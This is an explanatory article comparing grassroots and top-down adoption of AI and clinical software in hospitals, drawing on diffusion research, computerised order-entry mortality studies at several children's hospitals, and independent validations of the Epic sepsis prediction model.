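# How AI tools enter clinical practice: clinicians' own adoption compared with top-down rollouts

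## Two routes into practice and how diffusion research describes them

Clinicians use artificial intelligence (AI) to read medical images, spot patients who may be getting worse, look up diagnoses and treatments, and write up consultations. These tools enter practice in two main ways. In grassroots adoption, clinicians start using a tool on their own initiative, with or without their employer's knowledge. In a top-down rollout, an organisation, a vendor or a government introduces the tool for staff, who may or may not be free to decline it. Both are common. In *Hospitalists Are Already Using AI*, Maw, Pandita and Burden (2026) cite a survey in which two-thirds of hospitalists (doctors who look after inpatients) used AI at work, largely without their health systems' involvement. They also warn that electronic health records, which were introduced from the top down, brought burdens as well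 as gains.

The route by which a tool arrives has practical consequences. A doctor who chose a tool can stop using it, but a nurse whose hospital switched it on may not be able to. People have longer to learn a tool's faults when it spreads over a year than when it arrives all at once. A hospital that buys software usually keeps some record of what the software did, but nobody keeps one for an app on a private phone. Sociologists and marketing researchers were studying how new practices spread long before this software existed, and their work explains much of how the two routes differ.

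### From banned to compulsory

A tool's adoption route is how it came into use, described by who chose it and who could decline it. Grassroots adoption and top-down rollout are the ends of a scale, and most tools fall between them.

| Position | Who chose the tool | What it takes to avoid the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Banned but used | Individual clinicians, against a rule | Nothing |
| Tolerated | Individual clinicians, while managers look away or have no rule | Nothing |
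| Approved and optional | The organisation clears it, each clinician or team decides | Nothing, or saying no when a manager offers it |
| On by default | The organisation or vendor switches it on for everyone | Opting out, or ignoring the output |
| Compulsory | The organisation, vendor or government | Refusing an instruction, or working around the tool |

The top two rows describe shadow AI, meaning AI tools that staff use at work without their organisation's approval. The middle row often involves an approved list of products that an authority has cleared for purchase or use, though the choice to use one stays local. The bottom row is a mandate, a top-down rollout in which staff may not decline the tool.

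Some tools are hard to classify as optional or compulsory. Clinical decision support, software that gives clinicians alerts or advice about a particular patient, can be compulsory to see but optional to follow, as when an alert fills the screen and the doctor dismisses it. A product can also be optional for a hospital but compulsory for its nurses, if the hospital chooses freely from an approved list and then requires every ward to use the one it picked. Defaults are perhaps the hardest to classify. When a software update puts a summary at the top of each patient's record, nobody orders doctors to read it, but they can avoid it only by finding the setting that turns it off, and there may not be one.

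Tools also move along the scale. The 1983 edition of *Diffusion of Innovations*, the standard textbook on how new ideas spread, gives the example of seat belts in American cars. At first, owners paid to install belts if they wanted them. A 1968 law required belts in all new cars, but people could still choose not to wear them. Cars of the 1974 model year would not start until everyone in the front seat had buckled up, and the public disliked this so much that Congress reversed the rule. For most of that history, having a belt and wearing it were separate choices, much as buying an AI tool and relying on it are.

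### Rogers on innovations and decisions

*Diffusion of Innovations* (Rogers, 2003), the textbook that the American sociologist Everett Rogers first published in 1962 and revised four times, treats diffusion as a kind of communication in which members of a social system tell one another about something new through certain channels over time. Rogers stressed that this can be slow even when the evidence is good. In 1601 an English sea captain, James Lancaster, gave lemon juice to the sailors on one of his four ships. They stayed healthy, but by the halfway point of the voyage scurvy had killed 110 of the 278 men on the other three. The British Navy did not adopt citrus fruit until 1795.

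Rogers explained much of the variation in the speed of adoption by five attributes, as potential adopters perceive them. Relative advantage is how much better the new thing seems than the old. Compatibility is how well it fits people's values, experience and needs. Rogers's example of a bad fit is a campaign to get families in a Peruvian village to boil their drinking water. Local custom reserved boiled water for the sick, and after two years 11 of 200 families had taken it up. Complexity is how hard the new thing seems to understand and use, trialability is whether people can test it on a small scale first, and observability is whether they can see the results.

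In *Perception of AI Symptom Models in Oncology Nursing*, Nicholson, Sloss and colleagues (2026) asked 15 American cancer nurses about these five attributes as they applied to a hypothetical AI model that would predict when a patient's symptoms were about to worsen. All 15 agreed that earlier warning would help them, but ten expected the model to help them manage symptoms better and five were neutral. One nurse doubted she would fully trust it "until it proves itself", which relates to trialability and observability. The sample was small and recruited partly through social media and referrals, and no nurse had used the tool, so the study is evidence of what nurses would want to know before using it but says very little about what they would do.

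A general-purpose chatbot fits these attributes very well, because a doctor can try it in a minute, needs no training to start, and sees the benefit, a quick answer, at once. Its errors are much less visible, because a plausible wrong answer looks like a right one until somebody checks it. So a tool can have all the attributes that speed adoption while its users learn little about its faults.

The 1983 edition also sorts decisions by who makes them. In an optional decision, each person chooses independently. In a collective decision, the members of a group decide by consensus and usually all have to conform, as when the partners in a medical practice agree on one product. In an authority decision, a few people with power, status or expertise make a choice that everyone else carries out. Rogers added contingent decisions, which can happen only after an earlier decision. For example, a professor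 can choose to use a word processor only after the head of department has bought it. Shadow AI results from optional decisions, a mandate is an authority decision, and an approved list makes the clinician's decision contingent on that earlier approval.

Rogers thought authority decisions generally produce the fastest adoption, though the speed depends on how innovative the authorities are. The Navy took almost two centuries to decide on citrus and then, by his account, wiped out scurvy immediately. He also thought people often circumvent such decisions while carrying them out.

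### Did doctors copy each other, or the advertisements?

In the best-known study of doctors influencing doctors, James Coleman, Elihu Katz and Herbert Menzel looked at how physicians in four small Illinois cities took up tetracycline, an antibiotic that the drug company Lederle launched in November 1953. Interviewers asked 228 doctors whom they turned to for advice and with whom they discussed their practice. For 125 general practitioners, prescription records showed when each first prescribed the drug. The resulting book, *Medical Innovation* (1966), became a standard citation for the idea that new treatments spread by social contagion. According to a summary by Burke, Fournier and Prasad (2007), prominent doctors prescribed tetracycline earlier, and adoption among the less prominent depended a good deal on whether they had contact with prominent ones.

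In *Medical Innovation Revisited*, Van den Bulte and Lilien (2001) reanalyzed the same data and included marketing, which the original analysis had left out. Lederle's budget allowed for 105 mailings to every physician in the United States in the first year, about two a week, on top of journal advertisements and visits from sales representatives. Van den Bulte and Lilien counted advertising pages in three widely read medical magazines, assumed that the effect of past advertising faded by a quarter each month, and estimated each doctor's chance of first prescribing the drug in any given month. Without advertising in the model, a doctor with the greatest possible exposure to colleagues who had adopted had two to three times the odds of adopting of a doctor with no exposure. With advertising in the model, colleagues' influence was no longer statistically significant in any of the four versions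 they ran, and Lederle's advertising was significant or nearly so in all of them.

This evidence is probably less conclusive than it first appears. Their advertising measure varies from month to month but is the same for every doctor within a month, and it rose almost in step with the number of adopters, so the effect of advertising is hard to separate from the influence of colleagues. They also concede that a model that combines hearing about a drug with being persuaded by it could hide a real but weaker influence from colleagues. The doctors' own recollections suggest such an influence. Among 87 adopters, 52% named sales representatives as their first source of information and 5% as their last, while 10% named colleagues as their first source and 28% as their last.

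Other evidence is also mixed. Burt (1987), in *Social Contagion and Innovation*, concluded from the tetracycline data that contagion was not the dominant force. A later study of physicians in Manhattan, *The Role of Targeted Communication and Contagion in Product Adoption*, found effects of both marketing and contagion, with a "social multiplier" of marketing of about 11%. A new practice can also spread between colleagues with little promotion. Diagnostic and Interventional Cardiology (2014), a trade magazine, described an experiment at Northwestern in which researchers persuaded the laboratory not to announce a new test for infection and told only two intensive-care doctors, chosen at random. Nine months later, 20 of 36 doctors had used the test.

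When applied to AI tools, "grassroots" describes who chose the tool, not who prompted the choice. If a doctor and forty colleagues each sign up for a free account after seeing the same advertisement, each has made an optional decision, but from outside the tool appears to have spread by word of mouth.

### Letting, helping and making it happen

Hospitals are more complicated than a town of independent practitioners. For the UK Department of Health, Greenhalgh, Robert and colleagues (2004) reviewed research on how new ways of working spread in health services. Their review, *Diffusion of Innovations in Service Organizations*, distinguishes diffusion (passive spread), dissemination (planned efforts to persuade a target group) and implementation (planned efforts to make something part of an organisation's normal work). They placed these along a line labelled "let it happen", "help it happen"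 and "make it happen". Zatzick and Tuzzio use the same labels in *Let It, Help It, Make It Happen* to advise people running clinical trials. They point out that making it happen takes more than a decision, because somebody has to train the staff, and the staff have to keep choosing to deliver the intervention.

Greenhalgh's labels do not line up exactly with the scale of compulsion, because they describe the effort behind a tool's spread, while the scale measures staff's freedom to refuse it. "Letting it happen" covers both banned and tolerated tools, and a mandate is an attempt to "make it happen". But a hospital can put a great deal of money and training into an optional tool, and it can order staff to use a tool while giving them almost no help. A mandate with so little support is probably a bad idea. Greenhalgh and colleagues found that mandates from outside raise an organisation's motivation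 to adopt something but not its capacity to do so. They also reported that compelling individuals may raise the chance of initial adoption but lower the chance that the practice becomes routine. They graded the evidence on compelling individuals as moderate and indirect, meaning that it came from studies outside health services.

They also found that doctors tend to have informal, horizontal networks, which are good at spreading influence between peers, while nurses more often have formal, vertical ones, which are good at passing down decisions. If that still holds, doctors should be more likely to adopt AI tools on their own, and nurses should more often be given tools that management has chosen.

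### Voluntary and compulsory software

Research on office computing has dealt with compulsory use more directly. The Technology Acceptance Model (1989) explains people's intention to use a system by how useful and how easy to use they believe it is. Its successor, the Unified Theory of Acceptance and Use of Technology (2003), adds the influence of other people and the practical support available, and allows the effects of these factors to depend on whether use is voluntary. Viswanath Venkatesh and his colleagues, who developed the theory, found that pressure from bosses and co-workers affected people's intentions where use was compulsory, mostly early on, but had no significant effect where it was voluntary.

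Researchers on clinical AI have made little use of these models. *Bridging the Gap* (Peek, Capurro and colleagues, 2025) describes a review of 202 qualitative studies of clinical decision support, of which only 70 applied a theory of implementation. The 1989 model was the most popular, with nine uses, although its successor had been published more than a decade before the earliest of those studies.

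Usage figures give a hospital some indication of whether people find a tool worthwhile when use is voluntary, but they mostly reflect compliance when use is compulsory. A clinician who clicks through every screen without reading counts the same as one who weighs each recommendation. High use after a mandate is therefore weak evidence that clinicians accept the tool, and no evidence that they check its recommendations.

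### How much time each route leaves

Marketing researchers also produced the standard mathematical model of adoption, which Frank Bass published in 1969. If F is the share of people who have adopted, then

dF/dt = (p + qF)(1 − F)

The term (1 − F) is the share who have not adopted yet. Each of them adopts at a rate with two parts. The first, p, is pressure from outside, such as advertising or an instruction from management, and it acts however many others have adopted. The second, qF, is imitation, which grows as adopters become more numerous. Starting from nobody, the solution is

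F(t) = (1 − e^(−(p+q)t)) / (1 + (q/p)e^(−(p+q)t))

Two hypothetical hospitals have 200 clinicians each, and time is measured in months. In the first, a tool spreads almost entirely by imitation (p = 0.01, q = 0.5). In the second, management pushes the tool and imitation plays no part (p = 0.5, q = 0).

| Months | Mostly imitation | Outside pressure only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 39% |
| 3 | 7% | 78% |
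| 6 | 28% | 95% |
| 12 | 90% | over 99% |

After one month the first hospital has about three users and the second has 79. The three can find out that the tool invents drug interactions, or does badly with patients who speak through an interpreter, and warn their colleagues before they start using it. In the seventh month about 24 more people start, when 57 colleagues already have experience with the tool, more than two for every newcomer. In the second hospital the 79 start together with no experienced user to ask. Any checking habits they form in those weeks come from their own experience or the training they got before the launch.

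The adoption curve starts on the day of the launch, but preparation can start earlier. A hospital planning a rollout can spend half a year beforehand testing the tool on its own patients and deciding who checks what. Slow spread gives people the chance to learn but doesn't guarantee that they will. Users who are hiding the tool from their managers may not compare notes, and people copy bad habits as readily as good ones. A colleague who shows a friend how to phrase a question may also show by example that nobody looks up the answer.

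The model describes both paths but does not show which one a real tool took. An S-shaped adoption curve looks like the result of imitation, but Van den Bulte and Lilien point out that it can also arise when people differ in how much persuading they need, or when outside pressure builds over time. Researchers therefore have to ask the people who adopted a tool to learn why it spread.

### What can happen to clinicians' judgement

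Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence that should lead them to reject it. For example, an electrocardiogram (ECG) machine might print "normal" on a patient's trace. The doctor can see a change in the trace that suggests a heart attack, and the patient has chest pain, but the doctor accepts the printout and sends the patient home.

Deskilling is the loss of a skill a clinician once had because a tool now does that part of the work. For example, a children's nurse who used to calculate drug doses by hand works for some years with a pump that does it. When the pump fails, the nurse can no longer do the sum quickly or spot an answer that is ten times too high. Taking the tool away distinguishes deskilling from automation bias. A doctor misled by a printout would probably have read the trace correctly alone, whereas the nurse does worse alone than before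 the pump arrived. A study that only measures clinicians while they use the tool can detect automation bias but will miss deskilling.

An oversight norm is a shared working rule, written or not, about who checks a tool's output, how, and who is responsible for errors. For example, a practice might use an AI scribe, software that records a consultation and drafts the clinical note (Britain's National Health Service calls it ambient voice technology). The practice might agree that the doctor who saw the patient reads the draft before the next patient comes in, compares every drug and dose with the prescription, and is responsible for whatever the signed note contains. A norm can also be bad, such as signing all the notes on Friday.

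Some evidence suggests that how doctors work with an AI tool matters as much as the tool itself. Maw and colleagues compare two randomised trials of language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, as aids to diagnosis. In the first, giving doctors the model did not improve their diagnostic reasoning, and the model alone outscored them. In the second, doctors were trained to use the AI in a set order, either before or after forming their own view, and their accuracy improved markedly. The trials also differ in other ways, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the rules for using the AI, but it suggests that doctors benefit less from the tool when left to work out their own way of using it.

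### Four questions, and a number to distrust

The same four questions can be put to any tool, whichever route it took:

- Who chose the tool, and who could refuse it?
- What went wrong, and who noticed?
- What happened to clinicians' judgement and skill?
- Who set the rules for checking the tool's output?

Comparing incident counts for the two routes cannot answer the second question. For an error to become an incident report, somebody has to notice it, connect it with the tool and report it. Each step is more likely in an official programme, because records systems keep audit logs, managers know which patients the tool affected, and in many programmes somebody has the job of looking for mistakes. A doctor who types a question into a chatbot on a private phone leaves nothing in the hospital's records. If the answer is wrong and the doctor acts on it, the case looks like an ordinary error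 of judgement, and reporting the tool's part in it means admitting to having broken a rule.

Incident counts can make the more dangerous of two tools look safer. Suppose, using invented figures, that an official tool and an unapproved one each handle 10,000 cases a year. The official tool makes ten harmful errors, and audits catch six. The unapproved tool makes 50, and staff report one. The hospital then has six incidents on file for the safer tool and one for the more dangerous tool. Nobody knows how many cases the unapproved tool handled, so the hospital cannot turn its one report into a rate.

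Audits also complicate comparisons, because a rise in reported errors after a hospital starts checking may mean only that it is finding more of them. Comparisons are fairer when researchers examine a sample of each tool's output in the same way, whether or not anyone complained, or measure the same clinicians with and without the tool.

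## Order-entry systems in two children's hospitals

With computerised order entry, a doctor types each prescription, blood test or scan into a computer instead of writing it on a chart. The software sends the order to the pharmacy, the laboratory or the nurses. Most versions also check it against fixed rules and warn of an unusual dose, an allergy or a dangerous pair of drugs. These checks are a simple kind of clinical decision support, not AI. But hospitals generally made order entry compulsory, several children's hospitals bought it from the same vendor within a few years of one another, and researchers at three of them compared deaths before and after it was introduced.

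The pressure to install order entry came largely from outside the wards. In 1999 the Institute of Medicine, a US advisory body, estimated in *To Err Is Human* that medical errors killed 44,000 to 98,000 people a year in American hospitals. The health care industry then turned to order entry as an underused way to make patients safer, according to the California HealthCare Foundation's *A Primer on Physician Order Entry*. The Leapfrog Group, a national organisation of employers, wanted 75% of each hospital's doctors to order electronically. California Healthline's *Few Hospitals Installing Computerized Order Entry Systems* reported that fewer than 1% of private hospitals fully met Leapfrog's standards.

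Later research suggests that order entry does prevent errors, at least in adults. A 2014 meta-analysis that excluded studies of children, *The effectiveness of computerized order entry at reducing preventable adverse drug events*, pooled six studies and found about half as many preventable drug injuries with order entry as with paper (risk ratio 0.47, 95% confidence interval 0.31 to 0.71).

### Pittsburgh, October 2002

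The Children's Hospital of Pittsburgh wanted to be one of the first American children's hospitals to put every order through a computer. In October 2002 it moved the whole hospital to a system from the vendor Cerner in six days. Its intensive care doctors expected the change to save lives. Han, Carcillo and colleagues tested that expectation in *Unexpected Increased Mortality After Implementation of a Commercially Sold Computerized Physician Order Entry System* (2005), which studied children transferred from other hospitals for specialised care, many of whom needed immediate treatment.

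In the 13 months before the change, 39 of 1,394 such children (2.80%) died. In the five months after it, 36 of 548 (6.57%) died; at the earlier rate, about 15 would have. After adjustment for other factors that affect a child's chance of dying, the odds of death were 3.28 times as high under the new system (95% confidence interval 1.94 to 5.55). The unadjusted odds ratio was lower, at about 2.4, which counts against the idea that the hospital had simply received sicker children.

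Han and colleagues proposed delay as the explanation. The Hospitalist's *Code Pink* (2006) describes their reasoning, and Joseph Carcillo added detail in an interview, *Study: Implementation of CPOE can raise mortality* (2006). Before the change, doctors could write orders while a child was still on the way, so that the drugs were ready on arrival. The new system accepted no orders until the child had arrived and been entered in the admissions system. An order that used to take seconds could then take 10 to 20 clicks, and the hospital lacked working order sets, which are ready-made bundles of orders for common conditions.

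After the doctor entered an order, a nurse had to activate it and the pharmacy had to process it. If the child got worse in the meantime, the doctor could not add another drug, because the pharmacist's work on the first order locked the record. Nurses used to make up urgent drugs from a dispensing machine near the bed, but now they had to wait for the order to go through the computer. The computers sometimes froze. The new way of working also took doctors and nurses away from the bedside, where they might have noticed a change in the child.

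All of these problems can occur even when doctors order the right drug. A system that is good at preventing wrong doses can still get the right dose to a child too late. Carcillo thought the product probably worked fine for patients on general wards, for whom its makers had designed it, but not for children who needed many drugs quickly. He wanted doctors to have another way to order drugs in emergencies, but expected the hospital to reply that in that case it shouldn't have the system at all.

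Upperman, Staley and Friend (2005), from the same hospital, described the rollout as a success in *The introduction of computerized physician order entry and change management*, one month before Han and colleagues published in the same journal. Another study from the hospital, which Han and colleagues cite, found a significant reduction in injuries from drugs. Both accounts could be right, since one group studied drug errors and Han and colleagues studied deaths.

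### How far to trust the rise

Han and colleagues conceded that their design could not establish cause and effect. They studied one unusual group of patients at one hospital, with no comparison group. The five months they studied after the system was introduced ran from October to March, when winter infections might raise the death rate anyway, so they also compared matched five-month periods, and the association held. But there were few deaths, and the confidence interval runs from just under a doubling of the odds of death to more than a fivefold rise, so the size of any effect is very uncertain.

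The hospital also changed several things at once, which is a harder problem to fix. Schneider, Spooner and colleagues (2006) list five changes in *Perceived Increase in Mortality After Process and Policy Changes*. The hospital stopped taking orders before a child arrived, moved drug dispensing from a satellite pharmacy to a central one, separated nurses from doctors while doctors were ordering, introduced the software, and changed people's roles to support it. We cannot tell from the study which of the five mattered. This is a good argument against blaming the software alone, but a weaker defence of the rollout, because the hospital made at least some of the other changes because of the software.

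Christopher Longhurst, who led the later Stanford study, said in Healthcare Innovation's *CPOE and Patient Safety* (2013) that the whole rise came in the first three months. Mark Hagland, the interviewer, adds that Pittsburgh's staff identified the causes and reversed the rise. That pattern fits staff learning an awkward system, but a run of bad luck would also have ended after a few months, so the timing doesn't establish the cause.

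### Seattle and Stanford

Seattle Children's Hospital installed the same system in 2003. *Computerized Provider Order Entry Implementation* (Del Beccaro, Jeffries and colleagues, 2006) compared deaths in its 20-bed intensive care unit during the 13 months before and the 13 months after the change, and found no significant difference. Lucile Packard Children's Hospital at Stanford, another Cerner customer, began using computerized order entry in November 2007. Longhurst and colleagues reported in 2010 that deaths across the hospital had fallen by 20% after adjustment.

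| | Pittsburgh | Seattle | Stanford |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients counted | Children transferred from other hospitals | All children in intensive care | All children leaving the hospital, alive or dead |
| Months before and after | 13 and 5 | 13 and 13 | About 82 and 18 |
| Death rate before and after, unadjusted | 2.80%, then 6.57% | 4.22%, then 3.46% | 1.01%, then 0.72% |
| Statistically significant? | Yes | No | Yes, narrowly |

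Seattle's result is hard to compare with Pittsburgh's because the patients were different. Only 284 of Seattle's 2,533 patients came by transfer. Their death rate fell from 9.6% to 6.29%, which works out at 12 deaths among 125 children and then 10 among 159. A rough calculation from those counts gives an odds ratio of about 0.6, with a 95% interval from about 0.3 to 1.5. So Seattle very probably did not have a rise as large as Pittsburgh's over the full 13 months, but it could have had a modest one. Del Beccaro and colleagues also found a slight, non-significant fall in the first five months alone, but at Seattle's rate of admission that period covers only about 60 transferred children. Ammenwerth, Talmon and colleagues (2006), in *Impact of CPOE on mortality rates*, collected seven experts' views on the two studies and called the studies "almost non-comparable" rather than contradictory.

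The fall in mortality at Stanford needs the same caution as the rise at Pittsburgh. The confidence interval for the reduction runs from 0.8% to 40%, so it only just excludes no effect. In a press release from Lucile Packard Children's Hospital Stanford, *Stanford/Packard Study Shows For First Time Decrease In Mortality* (2010), Longhurst stressed that the finding was a correlation. The hospital had also changed its intensive-care staffing, started rapid response teams and set up a training programme for new nurses. Harm from medication, which order entry is meant to prevent, did not fall significantly. Longhurst's best guess was that faster treatment explained the fall in mortality, because urgent drugs reached patients 20% sooner after order entry was introduced. If so, treatment speed may have affected mortality in opposite directions in the two hospitals. But the objection that too much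 changed at once applies to the Stanford study as much as to the Pittsburgh one.

### What the hospitals did beforehand

According to Del Beccaro and colleagues, Seattle's leaders met with Pittsburgh's before they started and went over what had gone wrong there. Seattle then prepared standard order sets, kept a way to get drugs outside the system in an emergency, and told doctors and nurses to keep talking face to face. These steps correspond quite closely to the complaints in Pittsburgh.

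Stanford began its project in January 2006, one month after Han and colleagues published their paper, and spent nearly two years on it. Staff modified the product heavily and read published research in a monthly round of articles. The hospital's board received 32 measures, including the time from an order to its result, the number of spoken orders and, because of Pittsburgh's experience, deaths.

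Stanford nevertheless switched over all at once, which Today's Hospitalist's *Finally some good news about CPOE* calls a "big-bang" implementation, so a fast start can't be the whole reason for Pittsburgh's trouble. The amount of preparation and whether anyone has tested urgent cases beforehand seem to matter more.

In a similar case in adult care, a team at a hospital in Riyadh spent a year turning paper protocols into electronic order sets before an intensive care unit began using them. The team made technicians available day and night for the first two weeks and reduced intravenous orders that took more than three steps to a single step. Al-Dorzi, Tamim and colleagues (2011), in *Impact of computerized physician order entry*, found no change in deaths (adjusted odds ratio 0.98, 95% confidence interval 0.7 to 1.3).

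Published studies may make order entry look better than it is, since a hospital that sees deaths rise has reasons not to report it. In their reply, *Lessons From "Unexpected Increased Mortality"*, Sittig, Ash and colleagues (2006) praised the Pittsburgh researchers for their courage in publishing. One of the signatories, Michael Shabot, ran information services at Cedars-Sinai Medical Center in Los Angeles, where a compulsory system had publicly failed.

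### Cedars-Sinai's doctors refuse

Cedars-Sinai built its own system, Patient Care Expert, and launched it in October 2002, the same month as Pittsburgh. Some estimates put the cost as high as $34 million, a figure the hospital disputed. Only a fraction of the roughly 2,000 doctors who could treat patients there had helped develop the system, according to *Cedars-Sinai doctors cling to pen and paper*, a Washington Post report carried by NBC News. The hospital provided little training and switched everyone over at once.

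Doctors objected first to the time the system took. A lung specialist said that notes and orders that once took three minutes now took 30 to 40. Colleagues disagreed about this, and one doctor timed others with a stopwatch to show that they were exaggerating. Doctors' other main complaint was the software's warnings. The software rejected an infectious disease specialist's order for 1 gram of the antibiotic vancomycin. The recommended dose was 928 milligrams, but doctors round up because pharmacies dispense the drug in multiples of 250 milligrams. Many false warnings can cause alert fatigue, a tendency to ignore warnings, and a former chief of staff feared that one life-saving alert was hidden among the rest.

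Shabot pointed out that doctors had withdrawn 35% of the orders that set off an alert, which he took as a sign that the software was preventing harm. Some of those withdrawals probably did prevent harm, but the 35% would also include any reasonable orders that doctors gave up on because the computer wouldn't accept them, so it doesn't distinguish good warnings from obstructive ones.

In January 2003 more than 400 doctors confronted managers of Cedars-Sinai Medical Center at a meeting and voted almost unanimously to urge them to halt the order-entry system. The hospital suspended it the following week, according to an Associated Press story reposted by DocNotes as *Cedars-Sinai Medical Center suspends CPOE* (2003). Officials later said it would not restart before 2006, according to California Healthline's *Cedars-Sinai Will Not Restart Computer Physician Order Entry System Before 2006*.

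There were enough doctors to refuse the system together, and many had private practices outside the hospital. Nurses, who had spent years deciphering doctors' handwriting, were pleased with the system but lost it anyway. One veteran doctor had prescribed ten times the right dose of a drug for 20 years, and each time a nurse had quietly corrected it. This oversight by nurses was an unwritten norm, and it came to light only when the computer flagged the dose and the doctor assumed the computer was wrong.

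### Lessons for later tools

All four American hospitals required order entry, so the requirement alone cannot explain why deaths rose in Pittsburgh but not in Seattle or Stanford. Chance and differences between patients may account for some of the gap, and preparation and fit with the work probably account for a good part of the rest. These studies can't show whether optional order entry would have been safer, because no hospital in them tried it.

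The two hospitals show that the strictness of a mandate can matter to patients. Seattle required order entry but let staff bypass it in emergencies. Pittsburgh's doctors had no equivalent, and a few minutes' delay does the most harm in urgent cases. A hospital that makes an AI tool compulsory must also decide what staff may do when the tool is too slow or plainly doesn't suit the patient.

Maw and colleagues argue that the harms of electronic records came mostly from poor design and implementation, and they extend this lesson to AI tools that clinicians adopt themselves. The order-entry studies support it up to a point. But the claim becomes true by definition if people who already know the result call every success well prepared and every failure badly prepared. It is more useful as a prediction that a hospital can test before launch, for instance by timing how long an urgent drug takes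 to reach a patient with paper orders and then in a trial run of the software.

The effects of a mandated tool are easier to measure than those of a tool that spreads from doctor to doctor. Han and colleagues could compare deaths before and after because the whole hospital changed within a week. If the same doctors had adopted a tool one at a time over two years, there would have been no single date separating before from after, and any extra deaths would have been hard to distinguish from the usual ones.

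## Sepsis alerts from a vendor and from local teams

The warnings in an order-entry system follow rules written in advance, such as a maximum dose. Sepsis alerts have the harder task of predicting an illness before doctors have recognised it. In sepsis, the body's overwhelming reaction to an infection damages its own tissues and can make organs fail. At least 1.7 million American adults develop it each year and at least 350,000 of them die in hospital, according to *FDA clears first AI-based early warning system for sepsis*, a news brief from the infectious disease centre CIDRAP.

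Early warning of sepsis is attractive because delay is dangerous and the early signs, such as fever and a fast heartbeat, are common in many other conditions. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, cite research that links each hour's delay in treatment to a 4% rise in mortality, and CIDRAP says survival falls by up to 8% an hour. Federal agencies also judge hospitals on sepsis, which gives managers another reason to want an alert tool.

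### From a patient's record to an alert

The electronic record already holds most of what a prediction model needs, including age, diagnoses, pulse, blood pressure, laboratory results and drugs. Developers take the records of past patients, mark which of them had sepsis, and fit a model that separates the two groups. The best-known early model used logistic regression, which gives each input x a weight b and turns the weighted sum into a risk between 0 and 1:

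risk = 1 / (1 + e^(−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + bₙxₙ)))

The software recalculates the risk about every 15 minutes, shows it as a score from 0 to 100, and sends an alert when the score passes a threshold the hospital sets. A lower threshold catches more cases but raises more false alarms.

Researchers usually report how well the scores separate patients with sepsis from those without it as the AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The number of false alarms depends on the alert threshold and on how rare sepsis is, but the AUROC depends on neither, so a model with a respectable AUROC can still produce enough false alarms to exhaust the people using it.

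### The Epic Sepsis Model at Michigan

Epic Systems, which supplies patient record software to more than half of American hospitals, released its sepsis model in 2018. Managers chose to switch it on at hundreds of hospitals, many of which started without testing it on their own patients. Doctors and nurses could dismiss an alert but had no say in which model the hospital used.

Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested Epic's sepsis model independently and published the results in 2021. They looked at 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019, of which 2,552 (7%) involved sepsis. The model's AUROC was 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 Epic had reported.

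At a threshold score of 6, the model flagged patients in 6,971 stays (18%) and caught 843 of the 2,552 sepsis cases, missing 1,709 (67%). Staff would have had to assess about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis (6,971 / 843 = 8.3), even if they assessed each patient only once, however many times the alert went off. The researchers applied the threshold afterwards to stored scores, so this figure is an estimate of the workload the alert would have created rather than a count of what staff did.

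Many of the 843 patients would not have needed the alert, because their doctors were already treating them. Only 183 had not received antibiotics promptly. Staff would have assessed 38 flagged patients for each one whose treatment the alert could have sped up.

Singh explained the gap between the two AUROCs in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals apply inconsistently, and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. A model trained this way learns to predict which cases of sepsis clinicians will recognise and when they will recognise them. Singh thought Epic's definition of sepsis was not the one that matters to patients, but didn't think its analysis was wrong.

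### What Epic replied and what it changed

Epic replied that the researchers had chosen a low threshold, which would suit a rapid response team that wants to flag more possible cases, and that hospitals must tune the model before they use it. It also said that staff might otherwise have missed the 183 patients. Jercich reports this reply in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* and notes that the threshold was within Epic's recommended range.

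The point about thresholds is fair for false alarms. But the model already missed two-thirds of the cases, and a higher threshold would have missed more. Changing the threshold also would not change the model's AUROC of 0.63. The point about tuning is stronger, because the first model's accuracy varied widely from place to place. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUROCs from 0.47 to 0.83 across independent tests. According to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses, and those hospitals could make good use of a warning.

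University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a later test, on 77,000 hospitalised adults, of whether the model detected sepsis before doctors did. The model ranked patients correctly 87% of the time using scores from the whole hospital stay, 62% using only scores from before a patient met the criteria for sepsis, and 53%, close to chance, using only scores from before anyone had ordered a blood culture. Accuracy likely fell because the full data included signs that doctors already suspected sepsis, such as tests and antibiotics, and an alert triggered by those signs comes too late to help. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) found that the same version caught only 14.7% of cases in two county emergency departments.

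The commentary *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that staff at one large health system acknowledged 13% of the model's alerts in 2023. STAT's *In the battle of sepsis algorithms, performance alone doesn't predict victory*, from May 2026, says that doctors tuned the alerts out or hospitals turned them off. This alert fatigue isn't simply carelessness. If seven alerts in eight are wrong and the eighth often concerns a patient already on antibiotics, a busy nurse who skips them misses little on most days, but a nurse in the habit of skipping alerts will also skip the rare one that matters.

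Epic released a second version in 2022 and switched to Sepsis-3, an international consensus definition. STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms* reported that Epic had also begun recommending that each hospital first train the model on its own data. These changes address the Michigan criticisms quite closely. But Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* (2022) reported that, according to Epic, work on the new model began in February 2021, four months before the Michigan study appeared, so the study can't have prompted it.

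### How much better the second version is

Most of what people say about the Epic model refers to the first version, which more than 100 health care organisations were still using in August 2025. By then 95 organisations, with 731 hospitals, had the second. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) compared the two versions on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. The new version did better in all four, with AUROCs between 0.82 and 0.92 against 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. When the researchers set each version to catch 60% of cases, between 13% and 26% of the patients the new version flagged had sepsis, compared with 7% to 14% for the old one. The new version therefore flagged four to eight patients per true case, down from about seven to 14.

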